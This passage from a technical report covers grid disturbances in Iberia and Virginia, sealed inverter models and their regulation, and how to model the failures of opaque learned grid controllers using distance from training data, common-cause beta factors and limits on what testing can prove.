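- At 12:33:17, 928 MW of wind and photovoltaic generation across Segovia, Huelva, Badajoz, Seville and Cáceres.

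The first of these was a single transformer trip. Within seconds of the third, the Iberian peninsula fell out of step with the rest of Europe. Digital Substation gives the lost load as 25,638 MW in Spain and 5,900 MW in Portugal.

Some of the plants disconnected too early. According to *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the 472-page report, the panel found that some generators had overvoltage thresholds below the voltage that the rules required them to tolerate. Some also tripped without the delay that would have let a brief spike pass. But a plant could follow the rules and still make things worse, because Spain allowed its 400 kV network to reach 435 kV at times, and generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The margin between a permitted voltage and a permitted trip was 5 kV at most, and zero for some plants. Most other European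 grids keep to an upper limit of 420 kV.

The panel could not explain why another 208 MW of small wind and solar generation, about a tenth as much as the three main disconnections combined, ramped down or disconnected. Demand on the local networks also rose by about 317 MW, which the panel attributes partly to rooftop solar systems tripping on high voltage. Grid operators could not observe most of these systems, so the evidence comes from inverter manufacturers' data, which show more rooftop trips as the transmission voltage rose.

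Data were slow to arrive even from larger plants. Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that the panel received the data it needed from Portugal and France in good time, but had significant difficulty getting data from several distribution operators and generating companies in Spain. Some of the Spanish data were still missing when the panel published its factual report in October 2025. The final report recommends a permanent framework for sharing data, so that investigators do not have to negotiate access after each event.

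Inverter software was only part of the problem. The UK Energy Research Centre's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) stresses that neither too much renewable energy nor too little inertia caused the collapse. Several large conventional generators also failed to provide the expected voltage support, and operators had to manually switch the equipment that could have lowered the voltage. The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

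A modeller could have known much of this in advance, because the fixed proportion of reactive power and the narrow voltage margin were in the rules. The actual trip thresholds and delays at each plant, which determined the order and speed of the collapse, were much harder to know.

### Data centres in Virginia, 2024

Demand can disappear in the same way. On the evening of 10 July 2024, a surge arrester failed on a 230 kV line in northern Virginia, and about 1,500 MW of data-centre load dropped off the grid. NERC's review found that the data centres' own equipment, not the utility's, had disconnected them.

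The line's relays worked properly. After a fault, they open the breakers and then close them again in case the cause has cleared. They made three attempts at each end of the line, and because the fault was permanent, the area saw six voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres protect their computers with uninterruptible power supplies, which switch to batteries or generators when the grid voltage falls. Some of these supplies counted the dips and, after three within a minute, moved the load to backup power until someone reconnected it by hand. Six dips in 82 seconds must include three within a minute, so any supply with this rule that registered every dip was certain to disconnect.

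A single fault would probably have caused no lasting loss of load at these sites, but routine reclosing of the line set off the counters. Grid operators had not anticipated the loss of load. Planning studies had concentrated on the sudden loss of large generators, which lowers frequency. Here frequency and voltage both rose, and operators had to take equipment that normally supports voltage out of service.

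NERC set up a task force on large loads that year. In September 2025 it issued an alert recommending that utilities obtain better models of large loads and study how those loads behave during faults. Utilities had to reply to the alert but did not have to follow its recommendations.

### Sealed models

Inverter manufacturers usually supply their detailed models as compiled files. An engineer can feed in a voltage wave and see the resulting current, but can't read the logic that produces it. Manufacturers say they do this to protect their intellectual property. The control algorithm is a large part of what distinguishes one company's inverter from another's, and a competitor could copy it from readable code. Anyone can read the generic library models that ERCOT used for most of the Odessa plants, but they leave out product-specific features.

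NERC distinguishes a model's fidelity (whether it includes the relevant controls and protection) from its quality (whether its parameters match the equipment in the field). An engineer can check the fidelity of a readable model by looking for the trip function, but with a sealed model has to guess which conditions might trigger a trip and test them. The Texas files show how this can fail, because a model without the trip gives the same output as one whose trip the test has not triggered.

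NERC asks for "real code" EMT models, which contain the same control code that runs in the inverter. Such a model should include the inverter's hard-coded trips, even ones that the person preparing the file has forgotten. The argument for real code is based on the omissions at Odessa, and NERC's report does not include a trial in which such a model reproduced the event. The replay of the Blue Cut waves is encouraging, because running the real device on a real disturbance exposed the false frequency.

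Even exact inverter code would not have been enough to simulate the Odessa event. A plant-wide controller slowed the inverters' return to full output, which accounted for 153 MW of the lost solar output, and feeder relays tripped another 168 MW. Together these make up 29% of the loss. A modeller would also need the code or settings of those devices, possibly from other suppliers, and would have to simulate them together with the inverters.

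Computing time is also a constraint. With a typical step of 50 microseconds, an EMT simulation takes about 80 times as many steps as one that advances by quarter-cycles, and each step involves more equations. NERC recommended an EMT model of the whole Texas grid but acknowledged that it would be a major undertaking.

Nobody may be left who can produce a good model of an older inverter, even with full permission to share its code. After Blue Cut, one manufacturer estimated that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep injecting current at low voltage. NERC noted that some companies had gone out of business, and that others might have to rebuild the laboratories in which they had certified the old designs.

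### Tests against recorded events, and the rules

A sealed model is most convincing when it reproduces a disturbance that its maker did not choose. Testing this requires a recording made at the device being modelled. At Odessa, only one plant could supply waveforms from inverters that had tripped. By default, inverters do not save recordings of faults that manufacturers classify as minor, including overvoltage trips, although owners can ask for them. Most plants had measurements from their connection to the grid, but these don't show the brief peaks at the inverter.

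ERCOT had required EMT models since 2016 but generally had not checked them. From March 2021 it required owners to validate new models, check them against the settings in the field, and compare the EMT and positive-sequence versions. The rule did not apply to existing plants, and owners had trouble getting acceptable validations from manufacturers, especially for older equipment.

For years NERC relied on voluntary guidelines. At Odessa it found that most owners knew of the guidelines and did not follow them. The existing standard, PRC-024, was little help because auditors checked a plant's documents about its settings and not whether the plant stayed connected. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) then made more of this compulsory:

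- In July 2023 its Order 2023 required developers of new inverter-based plants to submit validated models when they apply for a connection, including an EMT model where the grid operator carries out an EMT study.
- In October 2023 its Order 901 directed NERC to write standards on inverter data, model validation, planning studies and performance, in stages up to November 2026.
- In July 2025 it approved PRC-029, under which plants must actually ride through specified disturbances. Some older plants can claim exemptions for hardware limits.

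Companion standards require recording equipment at the plants and an investigation when output drops unexpectedly. These requirements close the gap that kept the Odessa trips out of the statistics. In May 2025 NERC also issued a highest-level alert telling utilities and plant owners to correct weaknesses in inverter performance and models.

The three western events of 2024 with known losses came before most of these rules took effect, so they provide little evidence of how well the rules work. The recording requirements may matter most to modellers, because nobody can tell whether a sealed model is right without recordings.

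A ride-through standard also gives modellers a fallback, as the loadability rule does for relays. If they have no reliable model of a plant, they can assume it stays connected exactly as long as the standard requires. But plants in Texas tripped while the voltage at their connection was within the permitted range, and plants in Spain tripped below their required thresholds. A study that assumes compliance will therefore be too optimistic until someone has checked the plants.

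## Do learned controllers fail in the way relays do?

Like relays, learned controllers can work well on ordinary days but badly in conditions those days never produce. A flawed learned controller resembles a relay with an unsuitable setting more than one with a broken part, but it can go wrong in many more ways than either. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation, because grid operators have let very few of these controllers act on a real grid.

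### What acts on real grids

The clearest example of AI acting by itself on a transmission grid is in Switzerland. Swissgrid (2026), the national grid operator, describes an in-house tool that activates control energy, the reserve power used when generation and consumption do not match. The tool predicts how much the grid will need and automatically activates the cheapest offers. It went into operation between January and May 2025. An earlier version only gave advice, and staff used it so little that the company brought interns into the control centre to help. Operators now check the results regularly. Swissgrid calls the tool AI but does not explain whether a trained model chooses the activations or only forecasts the need for them, so it may not be a learned controller in the full sense.

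Most other tools only advise operators. At TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, a program called GridOptions suggests ways to reconnect equipment inside substations so that lines do not overload the next day. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, explains that the program screens the possible arrangements of nine substations with the DC load flow, narrows them to 20 or 30 plans and checks those with the full equations. A control-room operator then chooses a plan. The program works by search and contains no trained network. According to *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, from Delft University of Technology, the first AI tools in transmission control rooms have also only assisted operators.

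Newer assistants also leave the decision to people. The German research organisation Fraunhofer presented one called GridCompanion in April 2026, and according to VDE (2026) it does not intervene in grid operations. GridMind, from Argonne National Laboratory, uses a language model to run analyses and make recommendations. PJM, a large US grid operator, held its first summit on applying AI to its work only in October 2026 (Khan, 2026, *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*).

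Research has gone much further in simulation, mostly with reinforcement learning, which trains a controller by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Many of these controllers, called agents, run in Grid2Op, a simulated grid from the French operator RTE. In *Learning to Run Power Networks*, Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026) trained an agent to keep a 14-bus grid running for four weeks (8,064 five-minute steps). On runs not used in training, the agent at its peak lasted 98.4% of that time on average, compared with 10.5% for doing nothing. A European project, AI4REALNET, is trying to move such agents from simulation to real operation. According to Enlit's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source*, they would alert the operator when missing data prevent full autonomy.

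Learned relays are also mainly a research subject. *A Scoping Review of Machine Learning Applications in Power System Protection* (2025) lists detectors that were 99% or 100% accurate on simulated faults. Another detector in the review, which recognises when part of a local network is cut off from the main grid, scored 100% in a study with 583 simulated scenarios. Even if all 583 were test cases, the detector could still be wrong in one case out of 200.

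### Ordinary days and stressed ones

Reinforcement learning usually maximises average reward, which gives rare states very little weight. If a stressed state occurs in one step out of 10,000 and a controller's mistake there loses 500 units of reward, the average falls by only 0.05 per step. If the same controller gains 0.1 per step in ordinary conditions, it will score higher than a cautious one that does neither. Protection engineers made a similar trade-off, but deliberately, when they accepted some needless trips in exchange for never missing a fault. According to *Safely Mitigating Grid Imbalance* (2026), nearly all the basic designs of one common type of controller in power distribution maximise average reward, and conventional methods cannot guarantee that a controller will respect safety limits in use.

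Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PowerZooJax*, tested how much this matters. Their agents schedule 54 generators on a 118-bus grid for one day in half-hour steps. They trained one agent to cut operating costs alone and another with added penalties for overloaded lines and too little reserve capacity. They tested both on ordinary days and under stress, with either line ratings cut to 85% or demand raised by 15%.

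| Agent | Daily cost, ordinary days | Overload rate, ordinary days | With lower line ratings | With higher demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on cost only | £1.58 million | 36% | 49% | 41% |
| Trained with penalties | £3.50 million | 6% | 16% | 9% |

The cost-only agent has no hidden failure, because any test would reveal the overloads. The agent trained with penalties is more like a relay. It broke line limits about one time in 17 on ordinary days and one time in six when the ratings fell, although the agent itself had not changed. The penalties eliminated reserve shortages in all three tests but only reduced line-limit violations. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, reports a sharper drop for a Grid2Op agent, from 164 of 200 steps on ordinary runs to 50 after a forced line outage, but the paper is a visibly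 unfinished draft by a single author.

Stress does not always worsen performance. In *FLARE* (2026), language models planned how to restore power on a simulated local network. Changes to the network's layout, its share of local generation or its load had no consistent effect on the quality of their plans. The result is weak evidence about larger changes, as the paper acknowledges. The test also differs from one of a trained agent, because these models had not been trained on the benchmark, so its ordinary cases were no more familiar to them than the altered ones.

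### Flaws that ordinary tests miss

A relay with a jammed timer can stay in service for years because nothing in ordinary operation closes its other contact. Learned relays can have a similar problem, and the usual way of choosing among them can make it worse.

In *EvEMTBench*, Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues (2026) trained several kinds of fault detector on simulated waveforms from four grids between 20 and 345 kV. For each task, they picked the learned detector that did best on held-out validation data from the training conditions, then tested it on the same lines and substations with different operating conditions and faults. They compared it with a conventional overcurrent threshold, which checks the largest of the three phase currents against a single number. The score averages a detector's accuracy on windows with a fault and on windows without one, so a detector that always gives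 the same answer gets 0.5.

On one of the grids, with measurements from one end of the line, the threshold scored 0.916 and the learned detector 0.499. The learned detector, a random forest that combines the votes of 200 decision trees, reported a fault in nearly every window. Random forests had scored best in validation on eight of the twelve fault-detection tasks. Several then failed in the same way, while others stayed accurate, scoring as high as 0.98. A buyer could not have foreseen the failure from the validation data, because the forest had scored best on them.

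Neural networks held up much better. When validation had selected one, its score generally stayed high. On the same grid it scored about 0.99, compared with 0.916 for the threshold, but it used measurements from both ends of the line while the threshold used only one. Oelhaf and colleagues also warn that the altered conditions were not always harder. Errors in locating a fault on that grid fell from 16.1% of the line's length to 5.2%, partly because the new test used only five fault positions.

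A second experiment changed the relay's location instead of the operating conditions. In *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, Nadayil Kizhakkethil, Oelhaf and colleagues (2026) simulated a 110 kV grid with three buses and eight relays. They trained a small neural network on the voltages and currents at one relay, then ran it at all eight without adjusting it, and repeated this for each relay. The neural network had to recognise a fault anywhere on the grid from 50 milliseconds of local measurements.

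At the relay where it had trained, a network raised a false alarm in 8.8% of the windows without a fault. At other relays the average was 34.1%, and for the worst pair of relays it was 91%. But the F1 score, a common summary of accuracy, barely changed, from 0.730 to 0.734. In a thousand windows with this dataset's mix of faults, a network at its own relay would miss about 270 faulty windows and raise 28 false alarms. At another relay it would miss about 215 and raise 109. The F1 score counts both kinds of error equally, so the fewer misses largely offset the extra false alarms. That makes it a poor measure for a relay, where a false alarm can disconnect a healthy line.

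The team also measured how far the data at each new relay lay from the training data in the network's last hidden layer. Relays whose data lay farther away tended to have slightly fewer false alarms rather than more (a correlation of −0.38), so this distance would be useless as a warning of errors.

Even at their own relays, these detectors missed 40% of the faulty windows, and Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues warn against assuming that other designs would lose as much. Neither experiment tested the detectors on routine switching, which causes sudden changes in current that a relay must ignore. So the results support the claim that a learned relay can hide a flaw from ordinary tests, but they do not show how often a well-engineered one would.

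Some grid agents are designed to do nothing in ordinary conditions. The basic version of the agent that Zetto and colleagues trained leaves the grid alone until the load passes 98% of the limit, so weeks of quiet operation would reveal almost nothing about its decisions. Swissgrid's tool is easier to evaluate because it works all day and operators see its everyday mistakes, but its behaviour in a rare emergency would still be hard to judge from that experience.

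### Where learned controllers differ from relays

A relay, learned or not, can fail by opening a breaker needlessly or by not opening it when it should. A learned dispatcher can fail in far more ways. At every step, the agents that Pan and colleagues trained decide whether each of 54 generators runs and how much it produces, which makes 108 outputs. The on/off choices alone allow 2⁵⁴ combinations, or about 18 quadrillion. An engineer can find a needless trip afterwards because it leaves a healthy line out of service, but an order to run a generator at 200 MW looks the same whether it is right or wrong.

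Wrong orders of this kind are easier to stop, however, because a generator takes minutes to change its output and a program can simulate an order before carrying it out. In the *FLARE* experiments, such a check rejected 15,142 unsafe proposals from the language models, and no unsafe action reached the simulated network. The models were small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, so the best models of 2026 would probably make fewer unsafe proposals. Such a check also needs a safe fallback. On Zetto and colleagues' 14-bus grid, doing nothing kept the power on for about three days on average, long enough for a person to take over, but a grid that has just lost a line may leave less time.

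Relays and learned controllers also differ in what exposes a flaw. For most relays, engineers can draw the region of vulnerability on a map, because a fault has to be close enough to bring the apparent impedance into a zone. For a learned controller, the region is a set of input values that can come from anywhere on the grid. Each of Pan and colleagues' agents takes 410 inputs, any of which could in principle change the orders to any generator. For the random forests that collapsed, different operating conditions and faults were enough, without an event on a neighbouring line. The contrast is weaker for learned relays that measure only local voltage and current, and for some conventional relays, since the swings that tripped the Michigan relays in 2003 came from trouble in another state.

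Designers can limit the exposure by leaving inputs out. Zetto and colleagues tried four sets of inputs, from the loading of each line alone to everything the simulator provides. With line loadings only, the agent learned fastest and lasted 7,340 steps at its peak, compared with 7,287 for the full set. The result suggests that many inputs add risk without adding much skill, although the grid had only 14 buses and an agent without voltage measurements could not respond to a voltage collapse.

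Relays share flaws when engineers follow the same habits. In 2003, for example, long reaches made the trips a common-mode failure. Copies of one network have the same weights, so they share every flaw. The best field evidence comes from ordinary code rather than trained networks. At Odessa in 2021, one manufacturer's inverters all shut down in response to the same phase shift. Similarly, in simulations by Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues, networks trained at the relays on the middle bus gave false alarms in 50% to 81% of fault-free windows at every relay on the other two buses.

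Training a fresh network on the same data may not remove such a flaw. Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues trained the network from five random starting points, and the false-alarm rate at other relays averaged about 34%, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A utility that bought separately trained networks would therefore get less protection than it might expect if they had all learned from the same simulations. The experiment does not show whether the five networks raised false alarms at the same moments, which would matter in a cascade.

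The last difference is that a relay has a settings sheet and a long public record of operations. Swissgrid's tool has been running for about a year and a half, and the company's account of it doesn't include a count of wrong activations. Nothing like NERC's misoperation rate seems to exist for learned controllers.

A network's weights are in one sense a better record than a settings sheet. They do not corrode or jam, and anyone who has them can compute the network's exact response to any input. Technicians could not do that for the relay in Oregon in 1996, because nobody knew its connector had failed. But an engineer can work out from a reach of 200 ohms which loads will trip a relay, while nobody can tell from reading 770,000 weights (the size of the small network in the cross-relay experiment) which inputs will produce a false alarm. A flawed network is closer to the zone 3 relay at Sammis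 than to a jammed timer, because every copy would do exactly what training had fixed in advance, every time.

### The case for learned controllers

Engineers can test a learned controller far more thoroughly than anyone could test a relay in the 1990s. A technician could inject test currents into a relay for only a limited number of cases, and these tests could miss a defect, as they did in Oregon. Pan and colleagues trained their transmission agent on 20 million half-hour steps, about 1,140 years of operation, in under nine minutes on a single graphics card. At that speed, engineers could test a finished controller on centuries of simulated operation before connecting it to a grid.

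Researchers can also make rare events common in these tests, as the Cornell group did with importance sampling. Pan and colleagues, for example, could stress the grid on every test day by lowering the line ratings or raising demand. No utility would do that on its own network to test its relays.

Learned controllers sometimes beat fixed rules under stress, too. Pan and colleagues also trained agents to bid for five generating companies in a simulated electricity market. The agents earned £395,000 a day, against £303,000 for a fixed middle markup, and they stayed ahead of it when demand rose by 10% or wind output fell by 5%. But a rule of always bidding the highest allowed price earned even more, and profit is a poor guide to how safely a controller would run a grid. Learned controllers have a mixed record in control and protection. In the competitions that used RTE's environment, programs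 with hand-written rules or plain search took several top-three places, and the overcurrent threshold, a single number, beat the random forest.

The million simulated runs also contain only what the simulator can produce. Pan and colleagues' transmission task uses the DC approximation, so in 1,140 years of training the voltage never collapsed as it did in Wyoming in 2025. Oelhaf and colleagues state that their simulated waveforms do not fully represent real equipment, measuring instruments and communication links. At Blue Cut and Odessa, the inverters reacted to details that the planning simulations left out, so running those simulations a million times would not have uncovered the problem.

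## How can a simulation represent a controller whose failures are unknown?

A simulation can represent an opaque controller as a device that sometimes acts wrongly, with a probability that rises as conditions move away from its training data. The Cornell programs did much the same for relays whose defects nobody could locate. The modeller has to decide when a controller is exposed to failure, how fast its chance of failure grows, which wrong actions it may take, which controllers fail together, and how long a failure lasts. The relay modellers made all of these choices, sometimes by default, and several turned out to be wrong. Nobody can measure most of the numbers in advance, so the modeller has to run the simulation with many values and keep only the conclusions that hold for all of them.

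No published study seems to have carried out this whole procedure for learned controllers on a grid, though several have done parts of it.

### Exposure as distance from the training data

Bae and Thorp's exposure rule measures closeness on the network diagram, so it would have missed the first Michigan trip of 2003. It suits a learned controller even less, because the controller's inputs may come from anywhere on the grid. The apparent impedance used in the Cornell curve is a better guide, because it comes from the relay's own measurements. The nearest equivalent for a learned controller is the distance between its current measurements and its training data.

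A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which counts standard deviations from the average and allows for measurements that usually move together. For two measurements it is

d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

Here z₁ and z₂ are the measurements' deviations from their training averages, in standard deviations, and ρ is the correlation between the two measurements. Suppose voltage usually falls as line loading rises in the training data, so that ρ = −0.8. If the voltage is three standard deviations low and the loading three high, d is about 3.2. If both are three standard deviations low, d is about 9.5. The individual readings are equally unusual in both states, but d is larger in the second because low voltage on a lightly loaded line is rare in the training data.

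The program can treat the controller as exposed when d is larger than it is for 99% of the training states, a threshold of about 3 for two normally distributed measurements. It recalculates d after every outage, as the Cornell programs recalculated the impedance. The calculation requires the averages and correlations of the training data but not the controller's weights, and an owner may be more willing to share these statistics than the code.

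The distance becomes less sensitive to a single abnormal input as the number of inputs grows. One of the dispatch agents that Pan and colleagues trained has 410 inputs. If these were independent, d² would average 410 and typically differ from that by about 29. A single voltage five standard deviations below its mean would add only 25, which is less than the typical variation. The modeller should therefore compute the distance from the few measurements most likely to matter, and has to guess which those are.

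The evidence that distance from the training data predicts failure is weak. In the cross-relay experiment by Nadayil Kizhakkethil and colleagues, false alarms were slightly rarer at relays whose data lay farther away. Littlewood and Strigini give a general reason for doubt in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), where they write that software fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not because some identifiable stress becomes too high.

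An alternative is to watch the controller's actions instead of its inputs. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) defines a drift score for AI agents that gives 60% of the weight to broken rules and 40% to the difference between recent actions and those in a reference session. But that score requires a running controller, and the method here is for modellers who don't have one. A simple way to check whether the conclusions depend on the distance measure is to repeat the simulation with a cruder rule that exposes every controller in the region after any outage, and see if they change.

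### How fast the chance of failure grows

The load-dependent curve of Chen and colleagues is easy to adapt. The probability of failure is a low constant, p_low, until d reaches the exposure threshold, and then rises linearly to p_high at some larger distance. If p_low is 0.1%, p_high is 20%, and the rise runs from d = 3 to d = 9, the failure probability is about 0.6% in the heavily loaded state above and 20% in the lightly loaded one.

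One of the two faults in the relay version of this curve was that its rising part had no effect in the printed procedure. A modeller can catch this mistake by recording d at every exposure and checking that some values fall on the rising part.

The second fault affects what the probability means. The Cornell curve did not separate broken relays from bad settings. A trained network with fixed weights behaves like a bad setting, so p(d) should mean the share of states at distance d in which the controller would act wrongly. The modeller uses a probability because they don't know which states those are.

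A straight line may also be the wrong shape for the probability. Littlewood and Strigini note that digital systems respond discontinuously, and the random forests that Oelhaf and colleagues tested had the best validation scores but then raised false alarms in nearly every window. The modeller should also try a step function, in which the probability jumps to p_high at the threshold.

### Which wrong actions to include

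The Cornell programs simulated only one kind of wrong action, a needless trip of a line or generator, and left out failures to trip. They also removed one line at a time, even where the breakers would have disconnected a group of equipment. Elizondo de la Garza drew a fuller list from wiring diagrams, which a neural network doesn't have.

The modeller can list the possible effects of a failure instead of its causes. A model that let each solar plant lose its output would have covered both Odessa events, although their main causes differed.

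The equipment's ratings limit what a controller can do. Suppose a battery can supply or absorb up to 100 MW and is supplying 60 MW when its controller fails. If the controller freezes, the grid loses nothing at first, but the battery no longer responds to later events. If the battery stops, the grid loses 60 MW. If the controller orders it to charge at full power, the grid loses 160 MW. An agent that directs 54 generators could issue too many combinations of commands to try one by one, but the same three patterns, plus a random command within the limits, are a manageable set. The modeller should run each pattern separately, because an average over them would not describe any of them.

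### Which controllers fail together

Drawing each relay's failure independently greatly understated the chance of the joint Michigan trips in 2003. Thorp and Wang used a stricter assumption, letting only one exposed relay fail at each step because they reasoned that disturbances spread in one dimension. A model of learned controllers has to allow simultaneous failures, since copies of one network can all err at the same moment.

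Nuclear risk analysts have long dealt with a similar problem. A reactor has several pumps that do the same job, and if each failed independently one time in 100, three would fail together one time in a million. But pumps that share a manufacturer, a room and a maintenance crew can all fail from the same cause. The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment and treats each group as likely to share causes of failure.

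The beta-factor model is the simplest way to calculate the effect. It assigns a fraction β of each component's failure probability to a shared cause that disables the whole group, and treats the rest as independent. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) describes it as still the default in standards such as IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics.

If ten exposed controllers each have a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance that exactly k of them fail is C(10, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k controllers out of ten. Summing the terms from k = 3 to 10 gives a 0.00011 chance that three or more fail. If a fraction β = 0.1 of each controller's failure probability instead comes from a shared cause that disables all ten, the shared cause has probability 0.001 and each controller has an independent failure probability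 of 0.009. The chance of three or more independent failures is then 0.00008, so the total chance of three or more failures is about 0.0011, nearly ten times as high as before.

| β | At least one controller fails | Three or more fail | All ten fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.6% | 1 in 8,800 | 1 in 10²⁰ |
| 0.01 | 9.5% | 1 in 4,800 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 1 in 920 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.4% | 1 in 200 | 1 in 200 |
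| 0.95 | 1.4% | 1 in 105 | 1 in 105 |

In every row each controller fails 1% of the time, so records of individual controllers cannot reveal β. The first column also shows that a group with strong shared causes has failures on fewer occasions, so it looks more dependable until all its controllers fail together.

Bhardwaj and colleagues measured how often copies of one AI model fail together. They ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. When both agents used the same small language model, both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either did. If failures are rare and the two copies fail equally often, this corresponds to a β of about 0.95. Some of the joint failures may have come from the handoff, because the second agent worked on what the first one passed along. The tasks also involved language rather than grid control. Using a different model for one agent significantly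 reduced the association between their failures, and choosing that model from a different vendor made no further detectable difference.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) predicts that many AI agents will run on a small number of similar underlying models and so share failure modes. Modellers can consult outage records for transmission lines, but no comparable records exist yet for learned controllers. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) found in utility data that certain patterns of multiple outages occur much more often than random combinations.

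The beta-factor model's main weakness is that its shared cause always disables the whole group. Suppose instead that shared causes disable only two controllers at a time, with a 0.001 chance for each of the 45 possible pairs among the ten. Each controller still fails about 1% of the time, and any two fail together about as often as with β = 0.1, but all ten fail together about once in a trillion times instead of once in a thousand. *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* compares failure models that agree on every pair of components but differ in how many fail at once. So even good data on pairs would not show how large a simultaneous failure could be.

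### How long a failure lasts

Bae and Thorp's program drew at random, at every exposure, whether a relay would trip falsely. Chen and colleagues allowed a false trip only at the first exposure, an assumption that conflicts with the Sammis–Star trip of 2003.

Repeated draws overstate the risk of failure when exposure lasts for a while. On the curve above, a controller at d = 4 has a failure probability of about 3.4%. If the program draws again every five minutes for an hour, the chance of at least one failure rises to 34%, although conditions have not changed and the network would produce the same output each time.

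Meyur's relay simulation avoided this by choosing the defective relays before each run. A modeller can do the same for a learned controller by drawing a hidden tolerance, D, at the start, with probability p(d) that D is at or below any distance d. The controller acts wrongly whenever d reaches D and recovers when d falls back below it. A controller with D = 6 would work at d = 4 and fail at d = 7, much as the Sammis relay did not trip at a moderate load but tripped at a higher one. To represent a common cause of failure, the program gives a group of copies the same D with probability β. Each copy then fails when its own measurements reach that distance, so the failures can be spread over seconds or minutes.

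Recovery may be delayed after conditions improve, as it was for the inverters and data centres. In NERC's simulations of the western grid, the speed of recovery made a large difference to the frequency. The program therefore needs to track time within a day, which OPA does not do, and to include a delay before a person takes over. The delay should not be short by default, given FirstEnergy's inaction in 2003. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI risks to critical infrastructure, lists as an open question the timescales over which AI-related failures spread.

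### Why testing cannot settle the probability

If a controller fails with probability p on each test, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p ≈ 3/n, so 3/n is the 95% upper bound on p after n tests without a failure. Showing with 95% confidence that a controller fails less than once in 1,000 tries therefore takes about 3,000 tests without a failure.

Published tests of grid controllers are much smaller. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes a controller that completed 189 of the 208 scenarios in a final test that its developers had not seen. Even a perfect result would have shown only that the failure rate was probably below 1.4% per scenario. The developers had also used an earlier set of 208 scenarios 33 times to decide which features to keep, so a good result on that set is weaker evidence of how the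 controller would perform in new conditions.

The bound also applies only to conditions like those in the test. If one state in 1,000 is severely stressed, the 3,000 clean tests would include about three such states, and three successes show only that the failure probability under stress is below 63%. A tester can add more stressed states, but only of kinds that someone has thought of.

Butler and Finelli applied similar arithmetic to aircraft computers in their 1993 paper *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A tester trying to show that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would expect to wait more than a million years for the first failure when running one copy, or 114 years when running 10,000 copies.

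They also showed that testing cannot establish independence. In their example, three programs each fail about once in 100,000 hours, and two of them fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would reveal several failures of each program but would have only about an 8% chance of revealing a joint failure. An engineer who concluded that the programs were independent would underestimate the chance of a joint failure more than 300-fold. Experiments with less reliable software did find dependence. In the best known, by Knight and Leveson, 27 programs were written separately to one specification and run on a million test inputs. They failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder than others, so when one program fails on an input, the others are more likely to fail on it too.

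They also argued that an observer who has seen a system run for t hours without failure, and has no other information, should give it an even chance of running for another t hours. On that basis, a controller that has run for 18 months without failure should be given an even chance of running for 18 more. Any change to the software weakens that evidence because it may add a new fault. The same concern applies to a learned controller that its owner retrains every few months.

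Computers have since become much faster. In a follow-up, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that engineers can now run very long tests on emulators, and deny ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The main doubt is then whether the test equipment and the program that judges the answers are correct. The same doubt applies to learned grid controllers. At the speed at which Pan and colleagues trained their agent, three million simulated decisions take about 80 seconds, and a run with no failures would bound the failure rate at one in a million. But the simulator used the DC approximation, so the result would not cover low-voltage states.

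### Sweeping the unknown numbers

Testing can't determine the numbers, so the modeller should run the simulation across the full range the evidence allows. The ranges below are illustrative.

| Unknown | Range to try | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of failure far from the training data | 0.1% to 90% | Ordinary operation at one end, the worst cross-relay result at the other |
| β | 0 to 0.95 | Independent controllers at one end, two copies of one language model at the other |
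| Duration of a failure | Under a second to the rest of the run | Inverters and data centres since 2016 |
| Wrong action | Freeze, stop, reverse, random order | Ratings of the equipment |

An invented example shows what such a sweep can establish. Site A has ten 50 MW batteries, all discharging at full power and run by copies of one controller. Site B has a single 300 MW plant, and site C has two 40 MW batteries. A failed controller stops its equipment. The grid around each site can lose 100 MW of supply without cutting off any customers, and it cuts off load equal to any loss above that. The table gives the average load lost per exposure, in MW, if every controller has the same chance p of failing.

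| p | Site A, β = 0.1 | Site A, β = 0.9 | Site B | Site C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 3.6 | 2 | 0 |
| 20% | 27 | 72 | 40 | 0 |

The average loss varies by a factor of up to several hundred within each column, so none of these figures is reliable enough to publish as a forecast. Site C is harmless in every case because its whole output is within the margin. Whether A or B is worse depends mainly on β. When p is small, A is worse if β is above about 0.5, and at p = 20% the threshold is about 0.4. Above p = 30%, A is worse for any β because three or more of its controllers would often fail anyway.

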